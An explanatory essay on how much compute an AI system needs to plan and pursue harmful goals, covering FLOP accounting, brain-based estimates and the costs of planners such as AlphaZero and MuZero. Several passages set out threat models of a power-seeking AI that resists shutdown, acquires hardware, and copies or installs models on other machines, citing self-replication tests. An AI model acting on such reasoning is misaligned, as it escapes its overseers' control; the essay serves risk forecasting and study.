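# How much computing power an AI system needs to perceive, plan and pursue harmful goals, and whether today's hardware is enough

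## The question and the units it is measured in

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" means the arithmetic that computers perform to produce or run an AI system. Some abilities need far more compute than others. A program that labels photographs only has to take an image and return a word such as "lorry". A program that plans over weeks must also estimate where the lorry will be in an hour, choose among actions by their likely results, keep the same objective after an interruption, and find money or machines if the work requires them. The forecasting question is how much more compute the planner needs than the labeller, and whether the hardware for a planner that does serious harm already exists.

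The gap between the two programs can be divided into five steps. Recognising is sorting input, such as camera images or text, into kinds of thing. Predicting is estimating what will come next. Planning is choosing actions by their predicted consequences several steps ahead. Keeping to a goal means that choices made on different days serve the same end. Obtaining resources means getting money, accounts and, most importantly here, more hardware.

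Each step draws on the earlier ones, but later steps are not necessarily harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) observed that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Counting objects is close to plain recognition, so a system can evidently be weak at recognition and strong at problems that look much harder. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for the compute that planning needs.

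### The system at issue

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a definition of the dangerous planner that fits this question well. His system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
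- **Agentic planning.** It forms plans from a model of the world and carries them out in order to reach an objective.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

Existing software can have one of these properties without the others. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model a planner, since it may produce the text without aiming to bring anything about. As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried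 to stop people from switching it off. The system must also use the answers in its plans.

Carlsmith's definition counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, whatever algorithm it uses. This matters a good deal for estimating compute, because the definition covers both explicit search through possible moves, which can take a lot of compute, and whatever a language model does when it selects its next action. He deliberately made the definition easy to meet, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. The present question also involves harmful objectives and acquiring resources, but a system can meet the definition with a harmless objective, and by understanding the value of resources without acquiring any.

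### Counting arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures how much work a computation takes, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine does it. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this quantity as a unit. The H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Forecasters often express a mix of hardware in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total speed.

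Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses once to produce a model. Running compute, or inference compute, is the FLOP that each later use of the model requires. The number of parameters and the number of tokens determine both. Parameters, also called weights, are the stored numbers that make up a model. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads or writes one at a time. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

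Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for a given token. The standard rule is that running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the computer multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. So this model needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses this rule, six years after Kaplan and colleagues.

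Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward calculation takes 2, as before. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains why this takes about twice as much again: the computer must work out the effect of a change in the weights and also of a change in the inputs to each layer. For a model with *N* active parameters and *D* tokens of training text,

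training compute ≈ 6*ND*, and running compute for *T* tokens ≈ 2*NT*.

Training therefore takes as much computation as running the finished model over 3*D* tokens, whatever the model's size.

The 2-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, attention takes about *n*/(12*d*) times as much computation as the parameters do, where *n* is the number of tokens in view and *d* is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token. With a width of 1,600 and 1,024 tokens in view, attention adds about 5 per cent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, similarly puts attention at under 10 per cent of the total for the models it covers. With 100,000 tokens in view, attention in the same 1,600-wide model would take about five times as much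 computation as the parameters. Recent models are wider, and many use forms of attention that need less computation, so attention usually adds less than this. Still, the 2-FLOP rule gives only a minimum for any system that works through long records.

An agent is a model running in a loop in which it acts through tools, receives the result and acts again. Its records are usually long, and both the text it reads and the text it writes add to the computation. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) estimates this computation as 2 FLOP times the number of parameters times the total number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. It treats the computation for the rest of the loop, such as executing code, as negligible by comparison.

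Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, estimate that a highly active agent could write more than 5 million tokens a day. If the agent ran on the Qwen model above, that output would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, an average of 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or around a thousandth of the speed of one H100. Reading would add to this, perhaps many times over, but the agent would still need little computing power if only arithmetic is counted.

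### Memory and bandwidth

Memory is a tighter constraint. All 122 billion parameters must be held in memory, even though each token uses only 10 billion. At one byte each, they take up 122 gigabytes, more than the 80 an H100 holds, so Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran this model on two H100s. They ran a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a single 80-gigabyte A100, an older Nvidia chip. The smaller model runs on half as many chips even though it uses all its parameters for every token and so needs 2.7 times as much arithmetic per token.

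A computer can sometimes run a model that is too large for its graphics card's memory. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on a home computer whose graphics card had 12 gigabytes. The model took up about 21 gigabytes even after it was compressed by storing each parameter in fewer bits, so the computer's ordinary processor did part of the work. Long answers became disproportionately slow, but the content of the answers did not change.

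Part of that slowness comes from memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic units. The chip has to fetch every active parameter to write each token. A card that moves 500 gigabytes per second and runs a 10-gigabyte model, all of it active, can therefore write at most 50 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic units are. An estimate in FLOP/s alone tends to overstate how well a machine can run an agent.

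### Three readings of "feasible"

Much disagreement about whether dangerous AI is feasible on present hardware comes from different meanings of "feasible". A system is feasible for a laboratory if a leading AI company can build and run it, and feasible for an individual if a person of ordinary means can run it. A third meaning is that the system is self-sustaining, able to keep itself running on hardware it obtained.

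An individual can download an open-weight model or pay a company for access to a model on its servers. For downloaded models, *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory to run a compressed model of about 7 billion parameters, and either several larger cards or heavy compression for models of 14 billion or more. For paid access, Bollinger and colleagues note that a consumer laptop with an internet connection is enough. They price their 5 million tokens a day at around $75, or about $27,000 a year, which a business could afford more easily than a hobbyist.

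*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) estimates that downloadable models also trail the best models by six months to a year. This is a rough estimate, based on what the paper describes as common heuristics. If it is about right, anyone with suitable hardware will have access within about a year to abilities that only a company can offer today, though that hardware may still be beyond a household's means.

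Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far a laboratory's system can be from sustaining itself. Air and colleagues tested whether agents could install a working model on another machine without human help. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, but it installed a copy of Qwen. It could not install itself because it runs on its provider's servers and had no access to its own weights, not because it lacked skill or hardware. The weaker Qwen models had access to their own weights and could copy them.

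Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent would not need its weights if it could buy access to a model from several commercial providers under a pseudonym. Such an agent would cover its own costs, but it would run only as long as the providers kept serving it. It seems better not to count it as self-sustaining, though this is a borderline case.

### The argument in five premises

The case that today's hardware is enough for a dangerous system can be set out as five premises.

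1. Some amount of running compute suffices for dangerous planning.
2. Hardware of that size exists.
3. The compute that exists is enough to train such a system.
4. A harmful goal adds little to the compute.
5. The system could obtain the hardware it needs and hold on to it.

Few people who think of the human brain as a physical system will deny premise 1 outright, since people make dangerous plans with finite energy and a finite number of cells. The dispute is over how much compute is needed, and premise 2 depends on that amount. If the true figure is a thousand times higher than an estimate, a company with a large data centre may still have enough hardware while an individual has far too little. The compute a model uses can also vary. As Bengio and colleagues describe, developers now get better answers from a model by letting it use more compute on intermediate steps, so a model that plans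 badly with little compute can plan somewhat better with more, without any change to its parameters.

Premise 3 could fail even if the first two hold, because a machine might be fast enough to run a dangerous planner that nobody can afford to train or knows how to produce. By the formula above, training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The same amount of computation would keep one agent writing 5 million tokens a day for about 16,000 years, or 16,000 such agents for a single year. So whoever can train a system can usually run a great many copies of it.

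A harmful goal, for premise 4, is an objective whose pursuit injures people or takes what is theirs. A person may supply it, training may instil it, or the system may adopt it as a means of completing a harmless task. The reasoning behind the premise is that planning a theft takes much the same computation as planning a delivery. Premise 5, unlike the others, depends on access, money and the defences of other people's machines as well as on compute. It is also the least settled. In May 2026, Air and colleagues published their tests on deliberately easy targets. A month later, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that escaping from a laboratory and then independently acquiring resources requires capabilities that current systems "have not fully demonstrated".

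The three readings of "feasible" need different parts of the argument:

| Premise | Feasible for a laboratory | Feasible for an individual | Self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enough running compute is a finite amount | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. The hardware exists | In a company's data centres | At a price one person can pay, to buy or to rent | On machines within the system's reach |
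| 3. Existing compute can train it | Needed | Needed, though someone else may do the training | Needed, and the weights must be within the system's reach |
| 4. A harmful goal adds little | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 5. The system can obtain and hold hardware | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Even if premise 5 is false, therefore, a company might still be able to build such a system, and a person might still be able to run one for a harmful purpose. Similarly, the existence of a data centre large enough to run a system is weak evidence that the system could survive outside it.

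### An early forecast

The first of six premises in Carlsmith's 2021 report is that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build systems with his three properties. He gave this a probability of 65 per cent. He meant feasible for human developers, which is the laboratory reading. He assigned separate premises and probabilities to the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of controlling their objectives and the harm they might do.

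Carlsmith considered his estimate rough. He wrote that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, though a figure under 10 per cent seemed "weirdly confident" to him. At the time, he thought existing AI systems fell short on agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. His forecast drew in part on work by colleagues at the foundation Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65 per cent. Cotra's model uses the human brain as a reference point and extrapolates from trends in machine learning, so some of the uncertainty about how much computing a brain does also affects Carlsmith's 65 per cent.

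## Estimates of running compute based on the brain

The human brain recognises objects, makes plans and pursues them for years. If these abilities come from computation, a computer that carried out the same computation would have them too. The brain's computing power is therefore an upper bound on what premise 1 requires. A machine might need much less to plan as well as a person, since evolution may not have found the most efficient program. The bound is hard to quantify because a brain has no rated speed, so researchers have to estimate its computing power indirectly.

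### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, began with the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It picks out edges and movement in an image and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Robot vision programs did a similar job, and Moravec knew how much computing they needed, so he could compare the two. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, and for a rough estimate it can be treated as a FLOP.

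His calculation runs as follows:

1. Each of the million fibres reports on one patch of the image, so a single image yields a million detections.
2. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to make one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, which comes to 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

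The second step was based on decades of engineering. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 1,000 MIPS to get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. The fourth step is much weaker because it extrapolates from perception to everything else the brain does. It is valid only if a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much computing when a person plans a journey as a cubic millimetre of retina does when it detects an edge.

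The result also depends on the measure used for scaling. In another version of the calculation, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, Moravec scaled by weight and got a ratio of 75,000. That is close to his first figure, but weight and volume were bound to give similar results. Scaling by the number of neurons, the number of synapses or energy use instead can give a ratio anywhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

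Moravec gave his reason for treating perception as typical in a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998). He argued that the founders of AI research had gone wrong by imitating only conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs a great deal of computing and stored knowledge. On this view, a planner needs a large base of perception-like processing, so the retina is a fair sample of the brain's computation. This argument is less convincing now than it would have been in 1998, because current systems can answer expert questions and still miscount objects in a picture.

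Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-thousandth would have sounded about as reasonable, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

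Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000. Moravec accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating the brain neuron by neuron might take far more computing power.

He predicted that hardware of this power would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. He was close on speed, since the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card on sale by January 2023, runs at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. But he expected the machine to need 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and the card has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less.

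### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough treatment of the question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), written a year before Carlsmith's report on power-seeking. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. The accompanying summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one nearby. The count gives a number of bricks that is enough, but not the minimum.

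Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. Neurons send short electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate means that spikes arrive at synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second across the brain. The simplest model of each arrival takes 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case this model leaves out something important. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

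Besides the arrival of spikes, the estimate has to cover the process that determines whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Learning also changes the strength of synapses over time. He thinks the compute needed for this plausibly falls in the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, but he counts it as a significant source of uncertainty. He expects other kinds of signal, such as slow chemical messengers and activity in non-neuronal cells, to add little. He thinks they may well matter to what the brain does, but that most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

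One result Carlsmith discusses would make the estimate for the brain far higher. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that it would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

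Carlsmith does not treat this as strong evidence. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, and the researchers set a demanding target by trying to predict the neuron's voltage as well as its spikes. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, forecasting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, even though no one could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work.

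The functional method is a more careful version of Moravec's approach. It estimates the computing power software needs to approximate the work of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, adapt to changes in lighting and signal the absence of something it predicted. Neural networks that predict the retina's output take perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. But in the full report Carlsmith finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would take so much computation, and he suspects that the networks do more arithmetic than necessary.

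Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he uses guesses he calls "very made-up". His middle guesses are that the classifier would need 100 times more compute to be as good as a person, and that between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain does comparable work. These give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

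The other two methods avoid modelling the brain's parts. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. A computer matching the brain could need more, since the brain may compute in ways that erase few bits. The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information and infers how much arithmetic would go with it. Carlsmith did not check either of the two estimates made this way. The research group AI Impacts puts the figure between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, suggests 10¹⁴ or less.

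| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Counts of neurons, synapses and spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's figure for robot vision | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
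| Communication | The brain's internal traffic | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the probability that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. The first figure is the midpoint, in powers of ten, of his mechanistic range. He left it there instead of raising it because he found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program may not have to model each of them. The brain also had to grow, fit inside a skull and run on very little energy, constraints that a programmer doesn't face.

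Carlsmith himself acknowledges that these conclusions are uncertain. His training is in philosophy, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him lean towards low figures. Much also depends on the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists want a reason to add detail to simple models that have had some success, while others start from the full biology of the cell and want a reason to leave anything out. Current methods may be unable to settle this. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual techniques of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and alter freely, and found interesting structure but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

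One H100 at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The mechanistic range is therefore equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s, while 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million. A leading laboratory could afford anything in the mechanistic range, but a person of ordinary means could afford only the lower part of it.

### The case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from the mechanistic method and thinks Carlsmith was too cautious at almost every step. In 2023 he argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, which would mean one RTX 4090 has enough computing power for a human-level system. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, and that 0.1 spikes per second is a better estimate of the average firing rate than 1. He estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and assumes 1 FLOP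 for each.

Byrnes defends the single FLOP by comparing neurons with transistors. A model that captures everything measurable about a transistor has dozens of adjustable parameters, but treating each transistor as a simple switch is enough to reproduce what a chip computes. Similarly, a neuron may be complicated even if its contribution to the brain's computation is simple. Byrnes then argues that even this budget is generous, because modelling neurons one by one is like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying them directly. A programmer who understood the brain's algorithms could write them directly and save a further factor of perhaps 100, although Byrnes says he offers no justification for this number.

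Moravec allowed a byte of memory per synapse, but Byrnes originally thought that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reasoned from GPT-3, which he thought would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He guessed that it holds 100 times as much vocabulary and general knowledge as any person, so a person's would fit in about 1 gigabyte. If that kind of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can move about 10¹² bytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times per second.

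In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had confused the useful information in a brain with its storage capacity. A system that learns may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of faint possibilities, most of which turn out to be false. He did not change his overall estimate, but 100 gigabytes is four times what the single card can hold. His best answer to this problem is that a program might keep most of its knowledge in slower storage, much as a person's old memories often stay dormant until something prompts them.

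That overall estimate is a 75 per cent probability that a computer with one RTX 4090 could run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. It allows researchers about three years to make the program efficient after they learn how to build such a system. Other forecasters expected AI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers the test in that question much easier than matching von Neumann, and suggests that a huge, inefficient model might pass it.

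Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks much less computing power could be enough. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky believes a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also would not be surprised if human programmers could eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to store the knowledge needed in a complicated world, and it seems too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. The 1995 computer is harder to rule out, but a program that might take a thousand years to develop has little bearing on present risks.

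### Sparse events, dense chips and memory

The similarity between 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and a graphics card's rated speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is partly misleading. The card reaches that speed only on dense arithmetic, where it multiplies full blocks of numbers. The brain's activity is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a fraction of the neurons around it and most synapses are silent at any given moment. Carlsmith's mechanistic method counts only the synaptic events that happen.

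A card that imitated the brain with dense arithmetic would also have to process the places where no connection exists. If real connections fill a tenth of the possible places, the 10¹⁴ synapses become 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero. Updating every entry 100 times per second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, over a thousand times the card's rated speed. The program could skip the zeros and process only real events, but memory bandwidth would then be the limit. If each event requires one byte from memory, 10¹⁴ events per second require 10¹⁴ bytes per second, about 100 times what the card can move. Just storing one byte per synapse would fill the memory of about 4,000 such cards.

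Byrnes replies that these calculations estimate the computing power needed to copy the brain's wiring, while the original argument requires only a program that can do the same tasks. In the visual cortex, for example, each small patch apparently has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in the image. Byrnes admits that he has no equally clear example for the rest of the cortex, and the visual part is only about 18 per cent of it.

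The brain may also use its many synapses to reduce the arithmetic it has to do. A large, sparse network uses few of its connections at a time, while a compact one uses all its parameters at every step, so fitting the brain's knowledge into a small memory might increase the FLOP/s required. Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of the cortex does the sort of work GPT-3 does, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, then one thought uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. By the rules of thumb for language models, GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token, or about 10¹² if it also learns from it. The brain therefore uses between three and nine times as much compute per thought as the compact system uses per token. This result depends on treating one token as comparable to one thought, however, and GPT-3 was much less capable than a person.

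The objection seriously weakens the claim about one gaming card. Carlsmith's figure relies on cell counts, which neuroscientists can check, but the claim about the card also depends on a program that does the brain's work without the brain's layout, and nobody has written one. The objection has less force against the claim that a laboratory has enough hardware. A company can spread a very large model over thousands of chips, and each parameter that a chip fetches from memory can serve many copies of the system at once. Running the first copy therefore requires a lot of memory hardware, but each further copy needs comparatively little extra hardware.

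### What the figure bounds

The first program that works may also be far less efficient than the brain. Researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain much computation, and make up for it with more hardware. Byrnes considers this the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong. He does not think the first such program must need one of the world's largest computers, since far more people experiment on small machines than on large ones. A program a thousand times less efficient than Carlsmith's central figure would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s at full speed, which is within a laboratory's budget but far beyond a household's.

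The brain estimates therefore bound the hardware that would be enough if somebody already had an efficient program. They support premise 2 on that condition, most firmly for a laboratory. They don't show when anyone might develop such a program, and enough hardware can exist for a long time without one. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, the most Carlsmith allows, the worm would need about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a gaming card provides. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

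The brain estimates also leave out the compute needed for training. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. Carlsmith's figure for the brain was meant as an input to Cotra's estimates of training compute, not as a forecast of when such a system would arrive.

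## What planning costs beyond recognition

The brain sets an upper bound on the computing power needed for a kind of planner that nobody has built. For existing planners, researchers have published the size of the network, the hardware and the number of possible futures the program examines before it acts. These figures allow a rough comparison of the computing power needed to recognise a situation with that needed to plan an action in it.

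AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, shows what recognition alone requires. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It has about 60 million parameters in eight layers, and they trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Labeling a photograph takes one pass through the eight layers, which is roughly 10⁹ FLOP.

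### Looking ahead by search

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that does something close to recognition. It takes a board position and, in one pass, gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The planning comes from a tree search that runs this network many times before each move. One round of the search, called a simulation, has three steps:

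1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already examined, choosing the most promising one at each point.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined before, it adds the position to the tree and runs the network on it once.
3. It uses the network's estimate to update the average value of every move on the path that led there.

After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often. "Most promising" has an exact meaning, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write out for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. Slightly simplified, the search picks the move with the highest value of

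*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position. Suppose the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a value of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 60 tries, so it scores about 0.65. Move B looks slightly worse, with a value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2, but it has had only 5 tries and scores about 0.92. The search therefore examines B next. In this way it spends most of its effort on good moves without ignoring the others.

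AlphaZero's chess results suggest that a program that judges positions well can examine far fewer of them and still play well. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. In matches, it had a minute per move and examined 80,000 positions per second on four TPUs (Google's own AI chips), or about 4.8 million per move. Its opponent, the chess engine Stockfish, examined 70 million per second and won none of their 100 games.

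*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. The network applies most of them once to each of the 64 squares, so one evaluation takes about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP, not much more than AlexNet uses to classify a photograph. A move with 800 simulations takes about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP. A one-minute move takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, an average of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about a quarter of the rated speed of one H100.

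Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much search improves AlphaZero's play. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AlphaZero rated 1777 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability, and 2470 with 400 simulations. With that gap, the version that searches would score about 98 per cent of the points in a match against the other.

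### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it always knew exactly what position a move would lead to. Outside games, a planner usually has to learn what its actions do. MuZero does this with three functions that it learns together:

- The representation function turns recent observations into an internal state, which is a grid of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any points gained.
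- The prediction function estimates which actions are good in a given internal state and how well the game will go.

The search then works much as in AlphaZero, but it moves through predicted internal states instead of real positions. These states need only enough information to predict points, moves and results well, not enough to redraw the screen, so MuZero can ignore scenery that doesn't affect the game.

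With this design, looking ahead takes little computation. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where it received the last 32 screen images and ran 50 simulations per decision. By a rough count from the layer sizes they give, reading the screen takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP and each simulated step about 1.4 × 10⁹, so all 50 steps together take only about seven times as much computation as reading the screen. At 15 decisions per second, enough to play in real time, the total is about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or around a thousandth of an H100's capacity.

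MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for the median score across the Atari games. In Go, it kept improving when it searched for up to 100 times as long as it had in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only a little, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. More search helps little when a model's predictions are wrong, and the researchers write that the gains were presumably smaller in Atari because the learned model was less accurate there.

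MuZero also scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a human tester scored 4,753 points. A player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so a program that starts by acting at random rarely finds anything to learn from. More search at run time would not have fixed this.

### Planning from a camera

A robot has to predict the physical world, which is much less orderly than a video game. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that learned mostly by watching. Its encoder, which turns images into an internal state, has about 1 billion parameters and trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then added a 300-million-parameter predictor, which learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of robot video.

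To plan a movement, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, draws 800 possible arm movements at random and predicts the internal state that would follow each one. It keeps the movements that come closest to the goal, draws another 800 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image and the process starts again. Planning one movement took 16 seconds on a single RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's argument about the brain.

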